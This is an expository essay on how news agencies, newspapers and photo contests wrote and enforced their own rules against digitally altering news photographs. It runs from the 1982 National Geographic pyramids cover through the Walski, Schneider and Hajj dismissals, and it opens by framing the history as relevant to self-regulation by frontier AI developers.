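# How newsrooms and photo contests policed digital photo manipulation without regulation, and whether frontier AI developers could do the same

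## News photographs, digital editing and self-regulation

News organizations publish photographs as records of real events. Since the early 1980s, computers have let photographers and publishers alter these pictures in ways that an ordinary reader cannot see. News agencies, newspapers and photo contests responded by writing their own rules against changing a picture's content. They enforced these rules by dismissing photographers, withdrawing pictures, disqualifying contest entries and, in some cases, demanding the original camera file as proof that a picture was unaltered. Legislators and regulators played almost no part. This is self-regulation, in which an industry or profession writes rules and enforces them on itself without legal compulsion. The news industry's record matters to other industries that write their own rules, including frontier AI developers, which train the most capable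 general-purpose AI models.

### From the camera to the page

Many news pictures reach the public through wire agencies, which supply news and pictures to many outlets. The three largest are the Associated Press (AP), Reuters and Agence France-Presse (AFP). The anthropologist Zeynep Devrim Gürsel, in *The politics of wire service photography* (2012), calls them wholesalers because a subscribing newspaper pays for access to the whole feed and picks what it wants. She spent a month in the summer of 2004 observing AFP's Paris photo department.

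The photographer picks a handful of pictures, often from hundreds of frames, captions them and sends them to the agency. An editor on the agency's photo desk chooses among near-identical frames, corrects the captions and puts the ones chosen on the wire. AFP and its partners were then producing about 5,000 pictures a day. Photo editors at the subscribing newspapers make the final selection. Each of these people is a gatekeeper, someone who can keep a picture from the public by rejecting it. Contest juries play the same role for prizes.

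Reuters added a further check. According to the edition of its *Guide to Operations* online in January 2011, photographers working on laptops should do little more than crop, resize and set basic brightness levels, and leave other corrections to the picture desk. Suspicious handouts (pictures supplied by outside parties) went to the duty editor in charge, whose decision was final. Photographers had to stay reachable until their work appeared.

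After sending out a picture, an agency can also issue a kill notice, or "photo kill", instructing clients to stop using the picture and delete it. AP issued one in March 2024 for a family portrait of the Princess of Wales (Melley, 2024, *Why news organizations retracted the Princess of Wales photo*). By then the picture had millions of views on social media.

An agency's pictures could be published without a client's editor checking them. In June 2004 AFP's office in Nicosia, which served clients in the Middle East, decided not to send out pictures of a beheaded American engineer. The night editor in Paris overruled it and sent them to all clients, including those in the Middle East. AFP's photo director defended the decision by saying that clients choose what to publish, but some websites displayed the agency's feed automatically. The dispute was about gore, but an altered picture would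 have reached those sites the same way.

Newspapers mostly trust the agencies. Campbell (2014) surveyed 45 industry professionals in 15 countries for *The Integrity of the Image*, published by the contest organiser World Press Photo, and found that subscribers left ethical questions to the agencies and treated whatever the agencies released as trustworthy. Much of the checking therefore fell to a few agency desks, which work fast. At the 2014 Winter Games in Sochi, files from photographers for the picture agency Getty Images went by cable from the camera to the editors in about a second and a half, according to Gizmodo's *The Inside Story of How Olympic Photographers Get Such Stunning Images*. One editor then chose and cropped the picture, another corrected the colour and a third added the caption data, all within 30 to 40 seconds. At the 1996 Games in Atlanta, developing the film alone had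 taken two to three hours. By the Paris Games, Getty was aiming for as little as 26 seconds from shutter to client, according to Axios' *How Getty beams those incredible Olympic images around the world within seconds* (2024). A direct cable gives the photographer no time to change anything, but the desk has to take much more on trust when a photographer files from a laptop in a war zone.

### Faking before and after the computer

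People faked photographs long before they had computers. The examples in Georgia Tech's *Photo Tampering Throughout History* begin around 1860 with a famous portrait of Abraham Lincoln. The computer scientist Hany Farid explains in *Photo Forensics* (2015) that the portrait puts Lincoln's head on the body of the Southern politician John Calhoun.

Newspapers also manipulated photographs. In the mid-1920s the *Evening Graphic*, a New York tabloid, could not get its photographers into an annulment trial at which a lawyer had asked his client to strip to the waist. The paper's art director built the scene in the darkroom from twenty separate images and ran the result on the front page. *Ethics in Photojournalism* (Bersak, 2006), citing the textbook author Kenneth Kobré, reports that circulation rose 500 per cent almost overnight. A trade journal called the picture shocking, but Kobré presumes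 it was referring to the near-nudity, not the cutting and pasting.

Scientific American's *Digital Forensics* notes that the retouched pictures of Stalin's day took long hours in a darkroom, whereas anyone with a computer can now produce fakes that are very hard to detect. The skill and time required had given some protection, since few people could do the work and fewer could do it before a deadline. Software removed that protection. Photographers also use the same software every day for legitimate work, so owning it is no sign of bad intent.

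Many newsroom codes permit whatever photographers used to do in the darkroom. Campbell thinks this is a poor standard because a skilled printer could produce almost any fake there. He is right about what printers could do, but people in the trade seem to have understood the rule more narrowly, as allowing the modest lightening and darkening that ordinary press printers did.

### Alteration, cloning, toning and staging

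Alteration means adding, removing or moving content in a photograph after it is taken. An editor who erases a lamp post that seems to grow out of a minister's head has altered the picture, even if the minister stood where the picture shows. Reuters bans all additions and deletions to the subject matter and states that materially altering a picture will lead to dismissal.

Cloning, a common way to alter a photograph, means copying pixels from one part of the picture over another, usually to hide or repeat something. An editor might cover a discarded drinks can with a patch of lawn. Cloning also removes specks caused by dust on the camera's sensor, and Reuters allows it only for that purpose, with a brush radius below 100 pixels.

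Toning means changing brightness, contrast or colour. Nearly every published picture has been toned, and toning breaks the rules only when it hides content or falsifies colour. Campbell cites a Swiss tabloid that in 1997 recoloured a pool of water at the site of the Luxor massacre in Egypt to look like a stream of blood. Reuters has a usable test for darkening shadows, which is that some visible trace must remain of everything visible in the raw file, the camera's unprocessed data. Elsewhere the codes rely on adjectives such as "minor" and "excessive". None of the professionals Campbell consulted could say where minor became excessive, and they told him they judged case by case.

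A photographer who asks a mourner to lay the flowers a second time, and files the result as if it were the first, has staged the picture. Reuters forbids this on news assignments but lets photographers direct the subjects of portraits, provided the caption does not present the picture as spontaneous. The code of the National Press Photographers Association (NPPA), the main professional body in the United States, is slightly stricter. The version reproduced in CUNY's *Photo Ethics* bars photographers from trying to influence events while photographing them. Comparing files will not expose staging, because a staged picture can come straight from the camera unedited. It comes to light only if someone saw it happen or notices that the scene looks wrong.

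### Why a digital picture has no finished original

Anyone who doubts a print can compare it with the film negative, which holds the complete picture. Digital cameras produce no exact equivalent of a negative.

The sensor is a grid of light detectors, normally one for each pixel. Each detector measures how much light falls on it but cannot tell colours apart, so manufacturers cover the grid with a mosaic of red, green and blue filters. The usual arrangement is the Bayer pattern, which repeats in blocks of four pixels, one red, one blue and two green, because the human eye is most sensitive to green. Bryce Bayer proposed it at Kodak in 1975, according to *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021). A full-colour picture needs three values at every pixel and the sensor measures only one, so software has to work out the other two, which comes to 48 million values in a picture of 24 million pixels.

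The software does this by looking at neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. Suppose a pixel sits under a red filter and the four green pixels around it read 38, 42, 44 and 36. The simplest method averages them and gives the red pixel a green value of 40. This works well. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that a basic version of the method missed the true values by 3.37 on average, and attributes most of that error to noise already in the sensor's readings.

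The image then goes through white balance, contrast adjustment and noise reduction. If the photographer saves a raw file, which stores the single measured number for each pixel, these steps happen later on a computer, under the photographer's control. If the photographer saves a JPEG, the common compressed format, the camera does them immediately, using its manufacturer's settings. Many manufacturers build in a steep contrast curve, so two cameras can turn the same scene into visibly different pictures. This is why Reuters told its photographers to leave colour saturation on the standard setting and to switch off sharpening in the camera. Otherwise, a photographer could have exaggerated the colours before there was any file to compare.

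The original file, meaning the file as the camera recorded it, still works as a standard for checking whether the content of a news photograph has been changed. Campbell argues that because two thirds of the colour values are calculated, no original image exists, every picture needs processing in order to be a picture, and objectivity can no longer be the test of a news photograph. His premise is sound, and it weakens the idea of an untouched picture. It also helps to explain why the argument over toning never ends, since there is no neutral version of the colours to go back to. But his conclusion goes too far. Averaging neighbouring pixels can blur an edge or tint a highlight, but it cannot explain why a published picture has two soldiers when the raw file has one. Campbell concedes the value of the original file when he proposes that photographers keep an unmodified file alongside the edited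 one.

### Rules without a regulator

No central body runs this system. Bersak found that each American publication set its own standards, sometimes in writing and sometimes by habit, and he quotes Kobré as saying that photojournalism has "no Bible, no rabbinical college, no Pope". The NPPA can expel a member who breaks its code, but photojournalists can work without belonging to it. The serious penalties come from employers, clients and contest juries.

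In the United States, the Constitution largely explains why the government did not regulate digital editing of news photographs. A Florida law once entitled political candidates to a reply in any newspaper that had attacked them. Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the state legislature, invoked it against the *Miami Herald* over two editorials from September 1972. In 1974 the U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down as an intrusion into the work of editors. The court held that a responsible press was a desirable goal, but "like many other virtues it cannot be legislated" (University of Oregon, *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo*). Justice Byron White, concurring, described a "virtually insurmountable barrier" against government tampering with the print media's editorial content before publication.

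The case concerned words, and a right of reply differs from a ban on cloning parts of a photograph. But a state panel that decided which edited photographs newspapers could print would have taken over editors' decisions much as the Florida law did, and the courts would probably have struck it down too. The ruling did not change ordinary liability, so a person defamed by a doctored picture can still sue the newspaper.

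Law plays a larger role at AFP. A 1957 French statute set up the agency and obliges it to be objective and to resist control by any political, ideological or economic group. The newsroom decides the much smaller matter of how far an editor may darken a sky.

### Three questions to ask of the rules

Whether a rule that nobody outside the trade can enforce is effective depends largely on what the person or organisation responsible for a breach stands to lose. This reputational stake shows in dismissals, cancelled contracts, withdrawn prizes and public apologies, and in whether an organisation announces a breach itself or waits for someone else to do so. The stake is not always there. The *Evening Graphic* gained readers by faking a front page, whereas a wire agency sells pictures to newsrooms that cannot check them, and would lose most of its business if they stopped trusting it. Campbell's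 respondents thought that problem pictures were few relative to the number produced, but he argues that even a few can damage the credibility of the rest.

To judge how likely a breach is to be found, one can look at who exposed the known cases, how long after publication, at what expense, and whether anyone had an original file to compare with the picture. In *Farid founds 'digital forensics'* (2008), a profile in the student newspaper The Dartmouth, Farid said that detecting an alteration took far more time and money than making one, and put his usual fee for examining pictures at between $5,000 and $25,000. Six years later, most of the organisations in Campbell's survey still relied on their photo editors' eyes, and AFP was the only one he came across that ran forensic software in-house.

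The remaining question is how few companies control which pictures reach the public. Where three agencies distribute most pictures, a rule that all three enforce applies to almost everyone. Their control depends on how many companies would have to refuse a picture to stop it, and how easily its maker can go around them. In the spring of 2004, the world's headlines were dominated by snapshots that American soldiers, not agency photographers, had taken at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Many of the picture professionals Gürsel met that summer were already complaining that they had lost control over the images that mattered most.

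## The first digital alterations and the first written rules, 1982 to 1994

### The pyramids cover

The February 1982 cover of *National Geographic* showed a camel train in front of the Pyramids of Giza. The photographer, Gordon Gahan, had taken a horizontal picture, so staff at the magazine's headquarters used a computer to move the pyramids closer together to fit the vertical cover. They did not tell readers, who had no original to compare it with. According to the Museum of Hoaxes' *The Case of the Moving Pyramids*, no one might have noticed if Gahan had not complained.

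Wilbur Garrett, the magazine's editor, defended the change. In a 1984 *New York Times* article, which the Bronx Documentary Center quotes, the writer Fred Ritchin reported that Garrett saw it as a new point of view rather than a falsification, as if the photographer had stood a few feet to one side. Ritchin told Estes (2019), in *Reframe*, that he found this so strange he called Garrett back to check it. But moving a few feet sideways would have shifted the camels against the background and hardly changed the gap between two distant pyramids. Garrett's argument would also excuse too much, since an editor could rearrange a crowd or a battlefield and say that someone standing elsewhere might have seen it that way.

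The picture was also staged, though few people have remarked on this. The camels had passed while Gahan was still setting up his equipment, and he paid the riders to go by again.

Accounts differ on how much alarm the cover caused. *How We Spot Altered Pictures* (Goldberg, 2016), written by the magazine's editor, said that a "deserved firestorm" had followed and that altering a photo was never acceptable there. Ritchin remembers little reaction to his 1984 article, which he had expected to push the profession towards some system of labels. It drew three letters, including one from a literary agent who wanted to represent him and one from four men who had cancelled their subscriptions to *National Geographic*. Photojournalists hardly responded. Both accounts may be accurate, since subscribers could have been angry in 1982 and photojournalists indifferent in 1984. But the best-known written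 rules came only in 1990, so the cover cannot have been enough to produce them. Its fame probably grew as other editors acquired the same machines. Sheila Reaves, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin, suggested that moving something as enormous as a pyramid made people realise that an editor could also move a shoulder or a smile.

By the end of the decade the magazine had turned against altering photographs. Jan Adkins, its associate art director, told Lasica (1989) in *Photographs that lie* that staff had at first felt they should do whatever the machine could do. They would have removed a soda can from a picture of a park, for example. Adkins now thought that every such change, however small, had weakened the magazine's credibility, and promised that it would never again use the machine to move a pyramid, delete something unpleasant or add something missing.

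### Electronic picture desks

The machine was a Scitex, the most popular of the early digital imaging systems. According to Ryerson Review of Journalism's *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, a scanner in such systems broke a picture into millions of tiny dots and stored them as digital code on magnetic tape. An operator could then rearrange or copy the dots.

Large publications paid between $300,000 and $2 million for each digital imaging system, according to Lasica. They bought the systems to save money, because they could lay out a picture and send it by satellite to a distant printing plant without making a print. The systems could also alter pictures. Staff at *Time* demonstrated theirs in the company newsletter with two versions of a Manhattan street scene, one with several storeys removed from the top of a building. The newsletter assured colleagues that nobody would ever use such tricks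 to doctor a photograph in a Time Inc. magazine.

Lasica listed what editors elsewhere were already doing. *Rolling Stone* erased a pistol and holster from a 1985 cover photo of the actor Don Johnson, because its editor, Jann Wenner, hated handguns and a new shoot would have taken time and money. The *Orange County Register* turned the sky a smog-free blue in every outdoor picture it ran of the 1984 Olympics, and won a Pulitzer Prize for its photographs of those Games. An editor at the *Asbury Park Press* in New Jersey removed a man from the middle of a news photo by cloning part of a nearby wall over him. The makers of the book *A Day in the Life of California* moved a surfboard and replaced the whole sky on the jacket. The book's co-director, David Cohen, said, "All I know is it sells the book better."

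Where Lasica identifies who made or ordered a change, it was an editor or someone else in the office, not the photographer, so the people who decided what to publish were also altering the pictures. Gahan, too, had objected to what his own magazine did.

The wire agencies went digital for speed. In the mid-1980s a photographer in the field still had to make a print in a hotel bathroom and send it by telephone, which took about 10 minutes in black and white or 30 in colour (Elkort, 2007). AP then gave its photographers the Leafax, a portable transmitter that removed the need for a print, though a photographer quoted in NYU's *AP Leafax 35* still needed half an hour to send one colour picture. In 1989 AP introduced PhotoStream, a digital satellite service. *AP at 175, Part 7* (Komor, 2021) credits Hal Buell, the head of AP's picture operations, with planning the move out of the chemical darkroom.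 AP also worked with Leaf Systems on a computer that could store and handle photographs. It gave one to every member of its cooperative, so newsrooms across the American press had the means to alter pictures.

Cheaper tools followed, and by 1989 about half a dozen programs let people edit photographs on an $8,000 personal computer. Digital cameras were also coming, and Nancy Tobin, art director of the *Asbury Park Press*, told Lasica that the lack of any original print was "scaring everyone". Photographs edited on a Scitex at least still had a negative. In 1994 AP and Kodak brought out a news camera, the NC2000, that recorded straight to a removable drive holding 75 pictures.

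### The Associated Press memo and the photographers' statement

Lasica reported in 1989 that most newspapers already forbade retouching news photos and treated faking a photograph as grounds for dismissal. Some had begun to put the rule in writing for the new equipment. The *Asbury Park Press* banned electronic tampering with news photos at least a year before the better-known national texts appeared. It did so after its editor cloned the wall in one.

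The most influential early text came from AP. In 1990, as the agency moved to digital processing, its executive photo editor, Vincent Alabiso, sent staff a short memo, which Nieman Reports' *Photojournalism Dead?* reprints in full. He wrote that electronic imaging raised new questions but that "the answers all come from old values". Staff could not change the content of a photograph in any way. They could use only the established printing methods of burning, dodging, black-and-white toning and cropping, and could retouch only to remove ordinary scratches and dust spots. They had to keep colour adjustments minimal and tell readers in the caption if the colour or tone was abnormal. Anyone in doubt had to consult a senior editor immediately.

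Burning means giving part of a print extra light to darken it, and dodging means holding light back to keep it lighter. Alabiso was concerned partly because he thought broad words such as "enhancement", which people could misconstrue to cover almost anything, were replacing these craft terms. He tied the software to a short list of named techniques, which gave photographers a rule they could apply on the first day because they had been following it for years. This also made the electronic darkroom seem less of a break with the past, which suited an agency that was asking its members to trust the pictures that came from it.

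Alabiso's list of methods set no limit on how far a photographer could take each one. Booraem (2005), in *Practices of Manipulation by Professional Photojournalists*, questioned American news photographers who had worked with both film and digital files. They admitted that with film they had commonly darkened parts of a picture to draw the reader's eye, without a second thought. She concluded that they had become more cautious with computers. The old darkroom practice was therefore looser than the old values Alabiso invoked, and a photographer could use only the methods on his list and still darken a background until it disappeared. Alabiso left such cases to the judgement of senior editors.

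The National Press Photographers Association approved its Statement of Principle in November 1990, revised it in July 1991 and added it to its bylaws in June 1995, according to iMediaEthics' *NPPA has specific ethics code for digital photography*. The statement, reproduced in RTDNA's *Guidelines for Digital Manipulation*, calls accuracy the guiding principle of journalism and warns that technology can change a picture's content in a way that is "virtually undetectable". In it, the members "reaffirm" that accurate representation is the benchmark of their profession and apply the ordinary standards of fair and accurate reporting to anything done to a photograph electronically. The statement does not list techniques.

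The statement contains two tests that do not quite match. The opening condemns altering content in any way that deceives the public, which would seem to allow a clearly labelled composite, but the ending condemns altering the editorial content "in any degree", without reference to deception. A magazine art director could cite the opening to defend a labelled cover, and a strict picture editor could cite the ending to reject it. The statement also does not define "editorial content", so it gives little help in deciding whether a soda can counts.

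AP and the association both extended a norm that their members already accepted to a new tool. This probably explains why they could agree on rules so quickly, with no regulator pressing them. They only had to persuade people that faking a photo on a screen was the same as faking it by older means. But neither text sets a penalty, calls for keeping the negative or file for comparison, or explains how an editor might discover an alteration that the association itself called virtually undetectable. Dismissals for digital alteration became prominent only in the 2000s.

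Both texts also did not cover many of the people responsible for the 1980s alterations. Alabiso's memo bound AP's staff and the association's statement bound only its members, so neither applied to a magazine's art department. Publications had to write their own rules to cover such staff, and many did. Consumer Reports' *Photo Manipulation Policies* (2013) collects 38 policies from professional bodies, daily newspapers, news sites and online communities.

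Photographers also passed the norm on without written rules. Kliewer (2018), in *The Ethical Eye*, interviewed 25 photojournalists who had supplied British national newspapers. The papers had given them no codes or guidelines on manipulation, and they had learned an unwritten code from one another. They also complained that newspapers might alter a picture after the photographer had handed it over, much as *National Geographic* had done to Gahan's.

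### What editors told researchers

For *Digital alteration of photographs in consumer magazines* (1991), Reaves interviewed the editors of 13 magazines about which pictures they would alter digitally. All of them refused to alter news photos. They disagreed about feature pictures and covers, and their answers depended largely on the kind of magazine they ran. In work published in 1995, Reaves found that photo editors were also less likely to manipulate news pictures than other kinds.

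The editors were applying a distinction that Lasica had heard throughout the trade. A documentary photograph, such as a picture of a fire or a trial, is presented as a record of a real event, so editors may not alter its content. A conceptual photograph, or photo illustration, expresses an idea. Since it was already staged in a studio, editors saw little harm in altering it further on a computer. Covers usually counted as conceptual because they sell the magazine and art directors had long treated them as posters.

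Thirteen interviews cannot show how common a view was across the industry, and editors talking to an ethics researcher have reason to sound strict. Lasica's list includes news pictures that newspapers had altered, so practice did not always match the principle. The unanimous answer about news photos is still informative, because editors who disagreed about almost everything else knew their peers expected it and would have found any other answer hard to defend in public.

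A later survey of magazine professionals, *Is Seeing Believing?* (2005), suggests that the looser attitude outside news was far from universal. Fewer than four in ten respondents were willing to alter or enhance an image to make it easier to read, and a magazine's type and circulation helped predict their answers.

The distinction depends on someone deciding which kind of picture they are looking at, and readers do not take part in that decision. In February 1994 *New York Newsday* ran a front-page composite of photographs of the Olympic skaters Tonya Harding and Nancy Kerrigan that made the two rivals appear to be practising together. Stephen Isaacs, then acting dean of Columbia University's journalism school, objected that a composite photograph was not the truth.

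### One police photograph on two covers

Four months later, in June 1994, a much larger audience saw the same problem when *Time* and *Newsweek* both put the police photograph of the former football star O.J. Simpson on their covers after his arrest. *Newsweek* printed it unaltered. *Time* gave it to the illustrator Matt Mahurin, and its 27 June cover showed a less distinct picture of Simpson with darker skin and stubble. The Center for Digital Ethics and Policy calls the effect sinister. Many readers accused *Time* of racism for darkening the skin of a Black man who had just been arrested.

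*Time* answered its critics the following week in *To Our Readers* (1994). The editor conceded that altering news pictures was risky, since photography has value in journalism only because people trust it as a document. He also argued that photographs had never been neutral, because photographers choose angles and editors choose, for example, whether to run a smiling or a frowning picture of President Clinton. He added that every major news outlet retouched pictures to remove minor, extraneous elements. He thought Mahurin had raised a police photograph to the level of art "with no sacrifice to truth". The only fault he would consider was that readers could not tell the cover was an illustration until they turned to the contents page or found the original picture at the start of the story.

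His claim about other news outlets was too broad. Four years earlier AP had limited its staff to removing scratches and dust, and had not let them remove extraneous objects. He was right that choosing an angle also shapes what readers think. But a reader who sees a frowning president knows that the president frowned at some point, and nobody had photographed Simpson with that skin or stubble. Even if Mahurin had only changed the tone, AP's rule would have required a note in the caption.

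The editor also wrote that no single set of rules could cover every case and that the matter would always be subjective. But *Time* changed its practice, at least for the moment. The next cover used photographs by Donna Ferrato, who had spent 13 years documenting domestic abuse, and the editor assured readers that they were unaltered. He called it "almost painful" to have to say so.

The alteration was easy to spot because *Newsweek* had printed the same photograph untouched, and anyone at a newsstand could compare it with *Time*. The change to the pyramids had come to light only because Gahan complained. Few news pictures have an original that the public can see so easily.

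### An icon for altered pictures

Some people in the profession, including Ritchin, by then a photography professor at New York University, thought that disclosing alterations was more important than banning them. He told Estes that he had never been against manipulation and only wanted readers to know what they were looking at. He compared a documentary photograph to a quotation. A writer may paraphrase freely but may not change the words inside quotation marks, and he thought readers should be able to trust what is inside a photograph's frame in the same way.

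*Standards for Photography's Cutting Edge* (Boyle, 1992) reported that a programme on copyright at the university appointed a committee of five in the autumn of 1991 to work out labels for photographs. Ritchin sat on it with picture editors from the *New York Times* and *Newsweek*, the photographer Susan Meiselas, and Richard Weisgrau, who ran the American Society of Magazine Photographers. They wanted publications to label an untouched news picture "photo-reportage", a picture with added or removed objects "composite", and a picture of a model whose pores had been airbrushed away "retouched". Other labels covered posed portraits, arranged scenes, images made entirely by computer, and pictures taken under official restrictions, such as those at the White House. Ordinary darkroom corrections needed no label. The committee counted flopping a negative among these corrections, although it prints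 the scene as its mirror image and so puts a wedding ring on the wrong hand.

About 90 photographers, editors and media executives discussed the scheme at a conference in June 1992. Most agreed that publications should label pictures, especially when someone had added or removed objects. They could not agree on the definitions or on whether untouched pictures also needed a label. Michael Morse of the National Press Photographers Association supported labels but doubted that readers would learn so many labels without a heavy publicity campaign. He also asked "who checks?" about the inside credits in which some newsmagazines already disclosed altered covers.

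By May 1994, Campbell notes, the committee had simplified its proposal to an icon that would separate images made through a lens from those made by computer. The icon was a circle inside a square, representing a camera. Publications would add a crossed-out version to a manipulated picture, and photographers could use the plain version to vouch for an unmanipulated one. The mark would appear with the picture itself, unlike a line on the contents page. The Simpson cover came out eight weeks later with the fault that the icon was meant to fix, as *Time*'s editor more or less admitted.

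Hardly anyone used Ritchin's symbol. He could name the American Society of Magazine Photographers and an Italian magazine, *Airone*, among the adopters. Estes writes that the reasons for its failure are open to debate, but some were practical. NUJ London Freelance Branch's *If you Mac it, mark it* describes the problems that the British journalists' union's digital media group, which had been working on its own labels, found when it tried Ritchin's. On a web page, the symbol lost its corners unless it was fairly large. After half a year, someone pointed out that in Europe the plain version already meant that a garment could be tumble-dried. The branch designed an alternative, but its opposite turned out to be the CBS News logo.

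Publications had little incentive to use the mark, however well it was drawn. AP and newspapers with similar rules had no altered news pictures to mark. The magazines that did alter pictures, mostly on their covers, would have been putting a warning on the page meant to sell the issue. Readers also learn little from a mark that only some publications use, because an unmarked picture may be genuine or may come from an editor who ignores the scheme. Signed provenance records have since had the same problem.

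Only an authority that could bind nearly every publisher would have solved this problem, and the committee had no such authority. Weisgrau could only hope that the industry would endorse the idea "somewhere down the road". Norway's national press council, itself a form of self-regulation, required publications to mark any altered photograph with a logo identifying it as a *montasje*, or montage. Boyle thought that many American photo editors might shudder at the Norwegian rule. More than a decade later, few respondents to *Is Seeing Believing?* supported a similar device, "photation marks", which would have worked like quotation marks around an undoctored picture. Most preferred either to label altered pictures "photo-illustration" or to give no indication.

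## Dismissals and a shared rule, 2003 to 2014

Neither AP's 1990 memo nor the National Press Photographers Association's statement set a penalty for altering a news picture. Employers decided the penalties case by case from 2003 onwards, as a series of altered pictures came to light.

### Brian Walski's composite from Basra

On 30 March 2003 Brian Walski, a staff photographer for the *Los Angeles Times*, took about 300 pictures of British troops in combat and civilians running from the fighting near Basra in southern Iraq. None of them satisfied him, according to *Digital Deception* (Johnston, 2003). He joined the left side of one picture of a soldier and a crowd to the right side of another on his laptop, and sent the result to Los Angeles with 12 other pictures.

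The *Times* ran the composite on its front page the next day. So did the *Hartford Courant*, which had the same owner and received pictures through the company's internal service. Thom McGuire, who ran the *Courant*'s photo department, had edited about 500 pictures on the Sunday night and liked this one so much that he gave it six columns. Poynter (2003), the website of an American institute that trains journalists, reported that a *Courant* employee looking through images for a friend noticed that parts of the picture seemed to repeat. McGuire enlarged it by 600 per cent in Photoshop and called the *Times*.

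Colin Crawford, the *Times*'s director of photography, at first assumed that a satellite fault had damaged the file. He needed a day to reach Walski by satellite phone. Walski admitted making the composite, and Crawford fired him on 1 April, the day after publication. In an *Editor's Note* on 2 April, the paper named Walski, explained that several civilians appeared twice, and directed readers to an inside page that showed the composite beside the two originals.

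The paper's policy already forbade altering the content of news photographs, and when Johnston asked Walski whether a reminder would have helped, he answered, "There are no gray areas here." Crawford's staff found nothing wrong in Walski's other work, so he lost his job over one picture. Both halves of it showed the same soldier and civilians moments apart, and the composite probably gave readers roughly the right idea of what happened outside Basra. Crawford said that the paper would have nothing left if readers could not count on its honesty, and did not argue that the picture had misinformed anyone about the war.

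### Patrick Schneider and the colour of the sky

The next case, a few months later, was about toning. Patrick Schneider of the *Charlotte Observer* had won three awards from the North Carolina Press Photographers Association with pictures whose backgrounds he had darkened heavily. The association examined 16 of his raw files and found that his darkening had hidden parking lots, fences and people. Its board voted 4-0, with one abstention, to take the awards back, according to ZoneZero, a photography website that defended him. On 15 August 2003 the *Observer* announced that it had suspended him for three days without pay.

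Schneider told Poynter (2003) that he had used the tools of the darkroom "with more precision". He had a point, because AP's memo and the codes modelled on it allowed burning without setting a limit. Kevin Connor, a product manager at Adobe, which makes Photoshop, said that anyone who pushed such a tool far enough would wipe out detail, on a screen or in a darkroom. A writer for The Digital Journalist agreed that Schneider had gone too far in removing the whole background behind grieving firefighters, but did not object to burning itself. Many of the photographers Booraem questioned thought the profession had singled Schneider out. Kenny Irby, who ran Poynter's photojournalism programme and said he had dodged and burned all his life, proposed a workable limit, which was that toning goes too far as soon as it destroys something the camera recorded.

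By late September the *Observer* had written new rules that barred photographers from burning away backgrounds "under any circumstance" and from changing the colours of the original scene. The rules also covered contest entries and, according to Poynter's *Charlotte Observer Photo Correction/Editing Guidelines*, required photographers to hand in all their original digital files, including those from pictures they had already transmitted from the field. This let the paper's photo editors compare any picture with its source. AP's 1990 memo did not require photographers to hand in original files.

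Three years later that comparison led to Schneider's dismissal. In July 2006 the *Observer* published his photograph of a firefighter on a ladder against the early sun. The sky was brownish-grey in the original file and deep red in the paper. The editor, Rick Thames, announced the dismissal the day after publication. Thames told Popular Photography that the paper had written its colour rule because of the earlier case (*Newspaper Photog Fired for Altering Photo — Again*, 2008).

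Schneider replied that he had underexposed the picture to cope with the glare and was only restoring the real colour of the sky. If he remembered the sky correctly, he had arguably kept to the rule, which referred to the colours of the scene, not those in the file. But Thames's only record of the scene was the file. He said that a photographer whose camera fails has to go out and try again, just as a reporter with illegible notes cannot reconstruct what someone said. In practice, the *Observer* treated the original file as the scene, which made the rule enforceable even though the camera partly calculates the colours in that file.

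### Adnan Hajj and the smoke over Beirut

On 5 August 2006, during the war between Israel and Hezbollah, Reuters distributed a picture of smoke over Beirut by Adnan Hajj. Hajj, a Lebanese freelancer who had worked for the agency since 1993, mainly on sport, had used a cloning tool to add smoke. Charles Johnson, who ran the blog Little Green Footballs, pointed out that the smoke repeated itself and two buildings looked identical. Pinsent Masons' *Reuters reacts to doctored photos* reports that a Reuters photographer in Canada read the post and alerted his editors.

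Reuters sent its clients a kill notice and a corrected version of the picture, according to Popular Photography's *Reuters pulls doctored photo* (2008). By Sunday it had stopped working with Hajj, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Reuters takes a hit in the war*, and on Monday it withdrew all 920 of his photographs from its database. By then a second altered picture had come to light, in which he had turned one flare dropped by an Israeli F-16 into three. Hajj denied altering the jet picture and said he had been cleaning dust marks off the first picture on a laptop in bad light.

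His changes came closer to falsifying the news than Walski's or Schneider's, because they exaggerated events in a war. Motive did not affect the sanction. Reuters' chief executive, Tom Glocer, said four months later that an internal investigation had found the alterations deliberate but "aesthetic, not political".

The agency's own procedures had also failed. Photographers in Lebanon normally filed through the Beirut desk, but during the war Reuters had let them send pictures straight to its global desk to save time, according to *Reuters reveal fallout of Hajj controversy* (2007), published by EPUK, a British photographers' group. The *Telegraph*'s picture editor said an amateur could have made a better fake. Press Gazette reported that Reuters immediately ordered the most senior editor on the global desk to review every photograph from the region. In January 2007 Reuters announced that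 it had also dismissed its chief photographer for the Middle East for his handling of the case, and that editors had checked thousands of other pictures from the conflict and found no more alterations (Reuters, 2007). This is the only one of the five cases in which a manager is known to have lost his job. Reuters cited staff confidentiality in refusing to give further details about him, although news reports around the world had named Hajj, the freelancer. EPUK understood that the chief photographer had already joined a rival agency.

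### Reuters' rules after the scandal

Reuters already banned this kind of alteration. CBS News' *A Short Step From Cleaning To Altering?* reproduces the rule then in the Reuters handbook, as quoted soon after the scandal by Gary Hershorn, one of the agency's photo editors. It barred additions, deletions, and the use of tone or colour to disguise parts of a picture or change its context. In Snoddy's *How to save the face of a venerable news organisation* (2007), Reuters' editor-in-chief, David Schlesinger, said that altering a picture had always been explicitly a sacking offence.

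The revised code of January 2007 kept the ban and added instructions for individual tools. The version in Reuters' handbook limits cloning and laptop work, and also restricts the use of levels, which set the darkest and lightest points of a picture. Photographers may adjust levels only as far as the ends of the picture's histogram, a graph of how many pixels have each brightness. Sharpening must be set to 300 per cent at a radius of 0.3. Photographers may not sharpen selected areas, use the automatic levels command, install outside sharpening software or use the saturation control, which makes colours more vivid. A few months earlier, Hershorn had listed the saturation control among the tools Reuters normally used.

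Numerical limits are easier to enforce than adjectives because two editors can look at the same setting and agree on it. But the code still allows only "subtle" burning and forbids "excessive" colour change, so the numbers mostly govern technical quality, and editors have to judge the kind of darkening that got Schneider into trouble. The exception is Reuters' test for shadows, which an editor can check against the raw file. Lists of tools also go out of date. By 2014, Campbell noted, Reuters' list did not include Photoshop's Content-Aware Fill, which replaces an erased object with matching background. The general ban on additions and deletions did cover it.

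The new Reuters rules moved dust removal from laptops to the picture desks, perhaps so that photographers could no longer explain a cloned patch as dust removal. EPUK thought the change might mean that Reuters had accepted Hajj's explanation, but this seems less likely because Glocer said the alteration was deliberate.

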